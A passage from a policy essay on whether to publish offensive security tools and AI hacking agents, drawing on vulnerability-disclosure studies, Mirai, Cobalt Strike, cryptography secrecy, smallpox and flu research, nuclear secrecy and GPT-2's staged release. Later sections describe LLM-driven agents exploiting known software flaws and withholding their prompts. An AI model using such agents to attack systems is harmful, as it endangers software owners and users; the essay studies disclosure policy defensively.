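Left alone, the maker will deliver later than society would like. A public body can correct this by setting an earlier deadline, because lateness then hurts the maker too.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a secret flaw causes 1 unit of damage a day, because a few attackers find it for themselves, and a public one without a patch causes 10. A patch in τ days costs 3,600/τ, and the maker bears a quarter of its customers' losses. Ignoring damage after the patch, the results are:

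| Policy | Patch arrives | Damage to users | Cost of the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | Day 120 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Publish on day 60 | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Publish at once | Day 38 | 379 | 95 | 474 |

With the 60-day deadline, delaying the patch by one more day would save the maker about 1 unit of work but add 2.5 units to the customer losses it bears, so it delivers on time. Immediate publication produces the fastest patch and by far the most damage.

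Software makers seem to respond to the pressure of public disclosure. Arora, Telang and two colleagues compared flaws recorded by CERT and the security site SecurityFocus. They reported in 2010 that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models disclosure from the attacker's side. Releasing an update reveals the flaw to everybody, including people who will attack users who haven't installed it. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only if the attacker could have found a new flaw with little effort anyway. An agent's marginal risk depends on the same condition, and AI has probably made many more flaws easy to find.

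### Attacks after publication

Publication changes when attacks happen. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched records from 11 million Windows computers and found 18 flaws that malicious files had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed. Attackers had used them in secret for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000. However, the study could include only flaws that somebody was already exploiting, and security companies recognise more attacks once they know what to look for.

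*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws announced through full disclosure with flaws announced through limited disclosure, which is a more useful comparison for policy. Under full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. The first study compared a secret flaw with a public one, while this one compared two ways of making a flaw public, so their findings don't contradict each other. Limited disclosure seems to have postponed attacks rather than prevented them, but the delay can still prevent a great deal of damage if owners install patches in that time.

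The effect of full disclosure was larger in periods with many new flaws, possibly because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. This is worrying for 2026, when the number of critical flaws facing a typical organisation has risen by about half in a year. However, people may choose full disclosure for particular kinds of flaw, such as those the product's maker ignored when they were reported, which could confound the result.

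Releasing a patch can itself be dangerous because it can reveal the flaw to attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that a patch for a previously unknown flaw led to a spike in attacks, while a patch for an already public flaw reduced them. A flaw therefore stays secret at most until its patch is released, even if nobody publishes attack code.

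Releasing working exploit code seems to lead to more attacks than describing the flaw alone. In 1997 CERT announced a flaw in a type of mail server, and attackers made little use of it at first on one group of monitored networks. In late June somebody distributed simple scripts that exploited it, and over the next three months monitoring detected 285 attempts on the same networks. The people monitoring them concluded that most of these attackers could not have written the exploit themselves. This is weak evidence because it covers one flaw on one set of networks, and some of the increase might have happened without the scripts. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes a more recent case that fits the pattern, in which decoy machines recorded attacks on a Fortinet product within six days of the release of demonstration code.

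### Complete tools

An exploit loses most of its value once people fix the flaw it uses, but a tool that does not depend on one particular flaw can remain useful for years. In 2020 Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer looked for 129 open-source offensive tools in malware samples and in published reports on attacks. He found that attackers at every level used them, from petty criminals to state groups. The most popular were libraries for hiding code inside another program's memory and tools for controlling a machine remotely. Attackers rarely used tools that required real understanding to operate, even obviously powerful ones.

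The mapping shows which published tools attackers adopt. Like the discovery of CyberStrikeAI on a server, it can't show what they would have done without those tools. Litvak still concluded from it that researchers who insist on publishing could leave their code awkward to use, or give it unusual default values that defenders can search for. For example, Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows credentials, forges login tickets that last ten years by default, and careless attackers don't change that setting.

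The Mirai worm comes closer to a before-and-after test of releasing code. It took over cameras, routers and other household devices by trying factory-set passwords, then used them together to flood websites with traffic. Its main author published the source code on 30 September 2016, apparently so that having it would no longer identify him. Mirai had already knocked a well-known security journalist's website offline, so the original gang did not need the release to carry out attacks.

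In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis and colleagues followed Mirai for seven months using decoy devices, copies of the malware and traffic sent to unused internet addresses. They identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, which implies many independent operators, and recorded more than 15,000 attack commands. Infections peaked at about 600,000 devices in late November 2016, after one operator added a new way to break into home routers.

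Even here the size of the effect is uncertain. The source code of an older program for the same purpose was already public, and rival versions of Mirai competed for the same devices, so the number of infected cameras did not rise in proportion to the number of operators. The release probably increased the number of attackers more than their combined power. Its effects also lasted. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but in October 2024 the network company Cloudflare measured what was then the largest attack of this type on record, from a variant of their code. Owners rarely update a camera or change its password, and many cheap models cannot receive security updates.

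Cobalt Strike, the commercial testing program, shows what restriction can achieve after a leak. Its makers sold it only to customers they had vetted, but criminals used pirated copies for years. In 2023 its owner, Fortra, joined Microsoft and an association of health organisations in obtaining an American court order against the servers that ran these copies. In June 2024 police forces from several countries reported 690 internet addresses to hosting companies, which had shut down 593 of them by the end of the week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80% in two years.

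Fortra has a commercial interest in that figure, which also misses attackers who got better at hiding their servers. During the same period, some attackers moved to alternatives such as Sliver, which is free and open source, and Brute Ratel, another commercial tool with pirated copies. The figure therefore measures the use of one program, and is little evidence of how many break-ins the campaign prevented. But it shows that a determined owner can make a leaked tool less convenient to use. To do so, the owner needs a legal claim to the code, which anyone who has released it under an open licence has largely given up.

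### Prepublication review in cryptography

Officials have tried to control ideas in cryptography, the mathematics of codes, for longer than in computer security. In the early 1970s the NSA employed most of the Americans who understood the subject. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The following year three researchers at MIT turned the idea into a practical system called RSA.

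In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' association IEEE that publishing cryptography research might break arms export law. MIT held back thousands of requested copies of the RSA paper for several months while its lawyers considered the matter. Hellman presented his group's work in public as planned. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew the order after protests.

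The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group of mostly academics recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication, with the freedom to ignore any changes it asked for. Davida was a member and dissented. Some researchers took part, but academic cryptography kept growing, and public-key methods later became the basis of secure online shopping and banking.

Voluntary review kept very little secret, so it is almost no evidence of what secrecy would have prevented. Two secrets that governments did keep are better evidence. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, were the first to invent the main ideas of public-key cryptography, including the equivalent of RSA in 1973. Outsiders reinvented RSA within four years, and GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997. In 1974 IBM's designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a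 powerful way of attacking ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it about 16 years later.

IBM had already strengthened its own cipher, the US government's Data Encryption Standard, against the attack, so users of that cipher lost little by not knowing about it. But the Japanese cipher FEAL, designed in the 1980s, turned out to be very weak against the attack.

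Both secrets lasted for years, while the decompiled worm code stayed secret for a few weeks at most. Few people outside government could have found the mathematical results, and there were no copies on other people's computers. One result was rediscovered after four years and the other after 16, which also shows how hard it is to predict when rediscovery will happen, even within one field.

### The findings withheld in December 2026

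AI models may make that interval much shorter. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and agreed with officials what to disclose. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

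The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards based on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. On 2 December, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American systems to switch immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI will complete their switch in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. The technical head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

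This is a strong case for withholding, because people can install the new standards without knowing how to attack the old ones. An administrator in 1988 had to understand the worm to be sure of stopping it. Defenders here lose less by not knowing the attack, although knowing it might help them decide which systems to change first.

Secrecy about the details has already done harm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the government have named the affected standards or said how badly the findings weaken them. People online filled the gap with rumours that banks and much of the internet would be exposed within weeks. Markets also reacted, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*. The Financial Times revealed the source of the findings on 3 December,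 a day after the NSA's warning. By contrast, Anthropic had published separate results on the mathematics behind some of the newer standards, and outsiders could examine those. Johnson notes that the NSA has announced no plan to drop the standard concerned.

It is too early to know whether the withholding will work. Two laboratories reached findings of this kind within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too, although the joint statement does not make clear whether they found the same weaknesses. Open-weight models trail the best public ones by about half a year in hacking, and the unreleased models are further ahead, but nobody has measured the gap for this kind of mathematics. If it is about a year, the two companies will have replaced the weak algorithms in their own systems in time, but many hospitals and small firms will not. If the weak algorithms are ones that keep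 messages secret, replacing them will not protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

The companies also defend continued research into attacks, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing it won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument is in some tension with keeping the results secret, since adversaries could find them anyway. Secrecy is reasonable only if people switch quickly, because it then has to last only until they have switched.

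### What carries over to an agent

Coordinated disclosure applies directly to any stored attack procedure in the firm's code that exploits a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The firm can report the flaw and keep that procedure out of any release until the maker releases a patch. The disclosure deadline puts pressure on the maker, and the patch makes the procedure mostly harmless.

For the rest of the agent, there is no maker to notify and no single patch. In the invented example above, the damage would continue at the higher rate after publication, and a deadline would not pressure any particular company to stop it. A fixed 90-day delay was meant for a different problem, so the firm would do better to tie the delay to something it can observe, such as how quickly its clients repair what the agent finds, or whether someone else has published an equally good agent. If nobody uses the delay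 to make repairs, attacks will start later and do about as much damage.

The number of existing copies matters for agents much as it did in these cases. Withholding the worm's code was nearly hopeless because the worm had already copied itself to thousands of machines. An agent that has never left the firm is more like GCHQ's mathematics, except that a competent team with a coding assistant can now rebuild much of the agent in days or weeks. If dozens of clients already have copies, the firm is closer to Fortra's position and should expect a leak.

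The advantage of publishing a description instead of code has probably shrunk. Spafford could assume that turning his account into a new worm would take considerable effort, and the attackers of 1997 apparently waited for somebody's scripts. A reader can now ask a model to write the program from a description. The program often fails, as most of the supposed PHP exploits did in October, so withholding the code still stops some people.

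Mirai is the most worrying precedent for releasing a packaged tool to unskilled people. However, a Mirai operator needed little from any legitimate company once the copy was running, whereas an agent needs a model for every step. As long as attackers depend on hosted models, the providers can search their traffic for patterns typical of a published agent and close the accounts behind it, much as Fortra and the police went after servers.

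## What restriction achieved in biology and nuclear physics

People who want to restrict advanced AI often compare it with a deadly virus. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, asked in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He wrote that anyone who finds the answer obvious should think twice about publishing the algorithms and parameters of AI that matches human experts.

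One reader replied that biologists had already faced this choice and had chosen to publish. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps the genome of the smallpox virus in a public database. The reader argued that people who use the analogy have to show either that the NIH is wrong or that the AI release is more dangerous than the smallpox genome.

The reply defeats the analogy as an appeal to common sense, but it doesn't show that publishing was wise, and some scientists think the NIH is wrong. A genome is only information, so someone who wanted to start an outbreak would also need materials, which suppliers may refuse to sell, and laboratory skill, which takes years to learn. Model weights and agent code are information too, but a computer can run them directly. Someone who downloads a hacking agent still needs a model and the computing power to run it, but the agent supplies much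 of the skill. In this respect its code is more like a sample of the virus than like the genome, except that copying it costs nothing.

In 2024, Bengio thought open release was plausibly doing more good than harm, because the systems of the time were apparently too weak to cause a catastrophe. For stronger systems, he suggested a form of structured access, in which trusted researchers could study the code but not take a copy away.

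### The smallpox stocks

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The disease had killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to Tom Inglesby's *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018). Laboratories still kept frozen samples of variola, the virus that causes it. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) reports that only two known collections were left by the end of 1983. One is at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994, when it moved to VECTOR, a state laboratory in Siberia. This is the closest precedent for destroying a dangerous program, because two holders could have eliminated every known sample of the virus.

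Countries that had suffered from smallpox most recently were especially keen to destroy the samples. They had reason to worry about laboratories, since the last known case, in 1978, came from a laboratory accident in Britain. Edward Hammond's *Should the US and Russia destroy their stocks of smallpox virus?* (2007) called destruction an "overdue step forward" for public health and security. The Moscow Times' *Russia Can Keep Smallpox* (2011) reports that Iran led the call for immediate destruction at that year's WHO meeting. Iran argued that the stocks could fall into the wrong hands, and that scientists could develop vaccines and drugs without the live virus. Supporters of destruction accepted that undeclared samples might survive, but thought an international agreement would still make a release less likely.

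The case against destroying the virus was partly scientific. In *Killing a Killer*, Grant McFadden (2010) explains that variola naturally infects only people and that no animal reproduces the disease accurately. Researchers still had much to learn about how the virus shuts down several human immune responses. Other scientists objected to the precedent of destroying an archived species. The security concern was that the Soviet military had secretly turned variola into a weapon, and nobody could be sure that the two official collections were the only ones. If a hidden stock existed, the world would want tested drugs and vaccines.

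The first agreed date for destroying the two collections of smallpox virus was 31 December 1993, but both were still intact after it passed, according to Watanabe's *Poxvirus Research Advances May Stay Stock Destruction*. In 1994 WHO's expert committee voted unanimously for destruction, and most members wanted it done in June 1996. The World Health Assembly, made up of WHO's member states, postponed it until June 1999. In May 1999 the Assembly extended the deadline to 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). The Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) then authorised further "temporary" retention without a fixed date, because the research would not be finished in time. WHO postponed destruction by four years in 2007 (CIDRAP, *WHO postpones smallpox virus destruction by 4 years*) and by another three in 2011. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus. The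 next review is planned for 2029, or sooner if necessary, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

In 1995, advisers to the US government had suggested a way to prevent this. They wanted a short, focused research programme on drugs, vaccines and animal models. If nobody gave it enough priority to finish it in three to five years, they wrote, this should count as a sign that neither the research nor the virus was needed. But the research kept gaining new purposes, which by 2024 included preparing for mpox, a related disease. A firm that keeps a dangerous agent "for research" could easily keep adding purposes too, unless it decides in advance when the research would be finished.

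It is hard to say how much the delay achieved. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records the approval of the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in July 2018. The animal tests behind that approval used related viruses, so the drug only partly supports the case for keeping variola. By then most of WHO's advisers thought further vaccines could be developed without the live virus. They disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it, and a majority still wanted it for developing a second drug that would work differently.

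Keeping the smallpox stocks has not caused an outbreak. Every two years, WHO inspects the two laboratories that hold them. The United States left WHO in January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026), but WHO inspectors still visited the Atlanta laboratory that spring and found nothing that required immediate correction (WHO, 2026).

The official inventory was wrong. In June 2014 someone found 16 decades-old vials in an American facility that was not supposed to have any variola. Six contained live virus, including a previously unknown strain. After sequencing the samples, scientists destroyed them in front of WHO staff and other witnesses. Witnessing the destruction of known vials doesn't rule out forgotten ones elsewhere. A firm that erased its agent would have the same difficulty ruling out copies in old backups, on laptops or with clients.

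To make destroying the smallpox virus acceptable, WHO's committee wanted scientists to sequence it first, so that knowledge about it would survive. But sequencing also made destruction less useful, because destroying the samples would have removed the danger only until someone could turn a sequence back into a virus. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, claims in *Smallpox eradication* that destruction in 1996 would have prevented any risk of someone rebuilding the virus, because nobody had sequenced it by then. That is wrong, since researchers had published nearly complete genomes in the early 1990s, and almost 50 were online by 2010.

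### What horsepox changed

In November 2016 WHO's advisers learned that a laboratory at the University of Alberta had made a horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. The work became public in 2017, and a journal published the paper in January 2018. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it belongs to the same group of viruses as variola, which causes smallpox.

The scientists who did the horsepox experiments and their critics disagreed about which barrier still protected the world from smallpox. Noyce and Evans, who did the experiments, argued in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that talented scientists could work out the method from earlier papers without a blueprint. They thought the real obstacles were advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people can use, and pointed out that the methods section of a modern paper leaves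 out details familiar to experts. But the synthetic biologist Drew Endy, who advised WHO on variola, said the paper reporting the experiments contained things he would not have known how to do. More recently, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* described the protocol as one that many molecular biologists could carry out.

Researchers cannot test how much the paper helps by asking a sample of biologists to try making smallpox. If Noyce and Evans are right, it helped only people who were nearly capable already. Shevlane and Dafoe expect this group to gain most from publication, and it is the group Inglesby worries about. He thought the project's main risk came from the information in the paper and had little to do with a laboratory accident, which the university's safety officers would normally check for.

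The benefits were also open to doubt. The stated aim was a safer smallpox vaccine, but Gregory Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the scientific case for it was weak and the business case even weaker. The CDC had its own horsepox strain and later said it would have shared it. So the vaccine research required neither the synthesis nor its publication. Likewise, if the firm counts only the marginal risk of releasing a hacking agent, it should count only the benefits that defenders couldn't get in a safer way.

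Several people wrote to the publisher asking it not to print the paper, but an internal committee cleared it. Inglesby concluded that journals are a poor place to stop such work, because one journal can publish what others have rejected. He wanted special review before an experiment starts. By the time there is a paper, reviewers and colleagues have seen it and the researchers have spent years on the project.

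Noyce and Evans would rather regulate the products than the knowledge. Possessing variola is a crime in Canada, and WHO's rules bar all laboratories except the two repositories from holding more than 20% of its genome. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA also compare orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. After the horsepox synthesis, the American government and the industry looked for ways to strengthen this screening. Screening is a sensible response to public information, but it works only while people have to buy their DNA from a company that checks. Noyce and Evans noted that the cost of making genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years and that DNA printers were on sale.

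The synthesis of horsepox also weakened the arguments both for and against destroying the variola stocks. Destruction would now offer less protection, because a capable laboratory might be able to make the virus again. For the same reason, the fear of losing variola for ever is a weaker argument for keeping it. (WHO prohibits attempts to make live variola from DNA, though governments could change that rule in an emergency.) Deleting an agent's code would likewise offer less protection and be less final if a competent team could rewrite it.

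### The 2011 flu papers

In the autumn of 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted papers on the bird flu virus H5N1. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Each group had altered it so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in humans.

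The US government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could give advice but, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes, had no legal authority over publication. In December 2011 the board asked the journals to print the conclusions but leave out details that someone could use to repeat the experiments. It had never asked for this before. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) points out that in 2005 the board had quickly supported publishing work on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus.

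*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes the board's plan to give authorised researchers the full methods. Scientists who monitor bird flu could then have looked for the same mutations in the wild. But somebody had to decide who qualified in every country with bird flu and send them the withheld details. Board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for this and that "no agency was willing to take it on."

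In February 2012 a meeting at WHO in Geneva produced a letter in favour of full publication, signed by 22 people from 11 countries. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to review revised manuscripts. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote for publishing Fouchier's, subject to further scientific revision. The official reasons included the manuscripts' value for flu surveillance and new information in them that made the viruses look less dangerous than the board had first thought. It is impossible to tell how much the practical failure of redaction contributed. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

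Restriction therefore delayed the papers by about half a year. There is no sign that anyone was waiting to misuse them, and no known attack has followed, although few people could repeat the work and fewer would want to. The request also came after Fouchier had announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so other flu laboratories already knew that it was possible.

About 40 flu scientists also announced a 60-day pause in their experiments in January 2012, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that it lasted a year. The pause reduced the risk of an altered virus escaping by accident, because the laboratories most likely to cause an escape were the ones doing the research, and they had agreed to stop. A voluntary pause can't delay terrorists. An AI company that pauses tests of a hacking agent similarly reduces the risk of the agent escaping, whatever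 criminals do in the meantime.

### A paper with managed access

Thirteen years after the flu papers, Microsoft researchers found a way to share dangerous details with selected readers. While preparing a case study for a workshop, they had discovered that open-source AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that DNA sellers' screening software might no longer recognise them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team then generated many variants of known harmful proteins, ran them through screening programs and used other software to estimate which variants would still work.

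The study covered 72 proteins and more than 70,000 variants. The team worked confidentially with the makers of the screening software, who improved their programs before *Science* published the results in October 2025. The upgraded programs caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been toxic.

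The published paper explains the weakness and the repair. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the riskier data and code, sorted into levels by hazard. Applicants have to say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. The arrangement includes funding to run it and provisions for releasing the material if it stops being dangerous.

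IBBIS was willing to do the job that no agency would take on in 2012, but its job was also easier, because the protein paper had a software fix and readers could understand its main finding without the hazardous files. The people monitoring outbreaks needed the sensitive part of the flu papers. An agent's code can resemble either case, depending on who wants it. A company that writes detection rules may need all of the code, while a reader who only wants to know how well the agent performs doesn't need any.

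There is little evidence yet on how well the arrangement works. Useful evidence would include how many people have applied, how long they waited and whether anything has leaked. The tools the researchers used are still public, so a skilled team could probably generate similar variants itself. Managed access mainly delays people who could use the finished files but couldn't produce them.

Some developers of biological AI have withheld information earlier, when choosing training data. Euronews (2026) reports that the creators of Evo 2, an open-source DNA model, trained it without data on pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. The makers of ESM3, a protein model, also excluded certain viral sequences. This resembles publishing a hacking agent without its stored attack procedures. In both cases, the missing material may exist elsewhere, and a determined, skilled user could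 try to put it back.

### Fission in 1939 and 1940

Physicists tried secrecy before any government asked them to. At the end of 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that a chain reaction might be possible if each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits. In February 1939 he began asking colleagues in America, Britain and France not to publish measurements of those neutrons, because the results might help Germany build a bomb.

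Szilard's plan to withhold results needed everyone to agree, and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not. In March it reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, and in April it estimated three or four per fission. The Americans then published their results. Within days of the April paper, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had alerted the German authorities, and the army had a uranium project by the autumn. Szilard's campaign had delayed publication by a few weeks at most.

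The second attempt to restrict publication in nuclear physics went better. In June 1940 two physicists in California published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, then persuaded journal editors to send sensitive papers to a committee, which could hold them back until it was safe to print them. Nearly all the relevant American researchers cooperated. They discovered plutonium the following winter, but no journal published the discovery until 1946.

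A year later, France had fallen, Britain was at war and already keeping its own work secret, and most of the remaining open research was in one country with a few important journals. Authors could also still get credit, because the journals recorded when they received each paper. An AI company can't count on any of these conditions, since thousands of people can publish code without an editor.

Historians still disagree about how much the secrecy hindered Germany's nuclear project. The best-known example concerns graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor. Szilard and Enrico Fermi found in 1940 that sufficiently pure graphite would work, and kept the result to themselves. In early 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg tested graphite that contained impurities and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs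 attacked. If Fermi had published his result, Bothe might have noticed the mistake.

But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, did identify the problem of impurities, and army officials apparently decided that purer graphite would cost too much. Germany also spent far less on its project than the United States did. Fritz Houtermans, working in Berlin, independently concluded in 1941 that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for a bomb. Secrecy probably delayed the German project somewhat, but is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

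In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the Allies must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Soviet spies supplied far more information than the journals could have. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, and a shortage of uranium was one reason for the delay.

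### The Progressive case

Thirty years later the American government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no access to secret documents, had pieced together the basic principle from encyclopaedias, interviews and visits to weapons factories. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to print his article. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even when a private citizen works it out.

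The judge, Robert Warren, worried that the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. He believed that wrongly allowing publication would be an irreversible mistake. His claim was more careful than most warnings about publication because he specified who would benefit and what they would gain.

The order held for about six months, and the publicity encouraged other people to look for the secret. A researcher found reports with sensitive design information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, wrote a long letter to a senator explaining what he had worked out. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's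 article came out in the November issue.

Five countries had hydrogen bombs before 1979, and no wave of new countries followed. This is only weak evidence that the article was harmless, since nobody knows who read it with interest. A better explanation for the slow spread is that a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and a fission bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing either takes large plants, which are expensive and hard to hide from inspectors and satellites.

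An American experiment in the 1960s had already suggested that ideas were not the main obstacle to building a bomb. The weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a fission bomb from public sources. In about three years they produced a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. They had no fissile material, so the bomb was never built.

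### How an agent compares

The table compares these cases with an ordinary hacking agent. The entries for the agent assume that the attacker can get a suitable model.

| | Smallpox | Altered H5N1 flu | Nuclear weapons | Hacking agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Genome: instant. Virus: only in a laboratory | Paper: instant. Virus: only in a laboratory | Design: instant. Each bomb needs its own fuel | Instant, and every copy works |
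| Scarce materials | Live samples, or DNA that sellers screen | Virus samples and a secure laboratory | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | A capable model and the means to run it |
| Who could use it | Specialist laboratories | Specialist laboratories | Ten states have built them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own | Thousands of people, perhaps including novices |
| Independent discovery | A team rebuilt a related virus 36 years after eradication | Two teams succeeded at about the same time | Four years from the American to the Soviet bomb, with help from spies | Days to months |
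| Defences | 600–700 million vaccine doses in stock, and drugs | Surveillance, and vaccines that take months to make | Inspections and deterrence, but little protection from an explosion | Repairs that many owners install late |

An agent seems easier to copy than the biological and nuclear cases, usable by more people, and likely to be discovered independently sooner. All three differences make secrecy harder to maintain, and two of them also make a leak more harmful. The history of nuclear weapons is therefore a poor reason to expect a withheld scaffold to stay scarce. The bomb spread slowly mostly because its fuel was hard to get, and the nearest equivalent to that fuel for an agent is the model. Restricting access to the best models therefore resembles nuclear controls more than hiding a few thousand lines of code does.

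The comparison with AI agents works best for defences. Computer owners can repair many of the flaws that an agent exploits, and they can start before anyone publishes it. Governments similarly stored smallpox vaccines and supported new drugs while the known stocks of the virus were still held in two laboratories. That preparation didn't depend on the restriction lasting, because it would have been useful whether the next outbreak came from a theft, a forgotten vial or a synthetic copy.

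Judged by the skill a user needs, publishing an agent looks more dangerous than publishing a biology paper. Noyce and Evans could argue that their paper left out much of what an expert learns at the bench, so a beginner who followed it would probably fail. A finished agent contains much of the equivalent practical knowledge and applies it for the user. If the firm's agent lets a novice carry out an attack that used to need training, publishing it removes the barrier Noyce and Evans relied on. If novices still fail with it, publishing the code is more like publishing a genome, and there is less reason to withhold it.

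## Choosing what to withhold and who still gets access

A developer who decides against full publication can publish in stages, leave out a part, choose who receives it or weaken the product first. The firm could combine these options, since its scaffold, attack procedures and tests don't all need the same treatment.

### Publishing in steps

Staged release of AI systems began with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. At first it published a paper and the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

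The intervals between releases gave OpenAI time to look for misuse and let chosen outsiders study the larger versions. By November it had built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible the output was. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so the last increase in size seemed to make little difference to readers. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda.

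Staging the release was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but there is no proof that the delay prevented anything. OpenAI may have seen no misuse because few people wanted to misuse the model, or because nobody recognised its text. The Brown students had also put their copy online about eleven weeks before OpenAI's final release. Staging usually fails in this way, because a developer can't control when others release similar models.

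A hacking agent is harder to release in stages. The small versions of GPT-2 were weaker forms of the large one, so people could learn about the large one from them. An agent's code has no equivalent smaller versions, and a first stage without incidents is weak evidence of safety once a better model is available. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites a reported 16- to 25-fold improvement in Cochise, the Active Directory agent, with the models that appeared around November 2025. Anyone who had published such an agent in October and monitored it for a month would have observed a much weaker tool than the one those models made possible. The firm should therefore test the agent with the newest models before each new stage, instead of moving on at a set date.

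### Leaving out a part

In April 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois described an agent that could exploit known software flaws. Running on GPT-4, it exploited 87% of 15 flaws when given a public description of each, and 7% without the descriptions. The agent had only 91 lines of code. The researchers told OpenAI before they published, and OpenAI asked them not to release the prompts. They kept the prompts out of the paper and offered to supply them on request.

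This kind of release warns the public and the model's provider without giving attackers the exact instructions. Withholding the prompts probably gave little protection, because prompts are easy to rewrite. It also kept outsiders from checking the result. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, objected that working exploits for most of the flaws were easy to find online and that the agent could search the web. Without the prompts or a record of the runs, readers couldn't tell whether the agent had worked out the exploits or looked them up.

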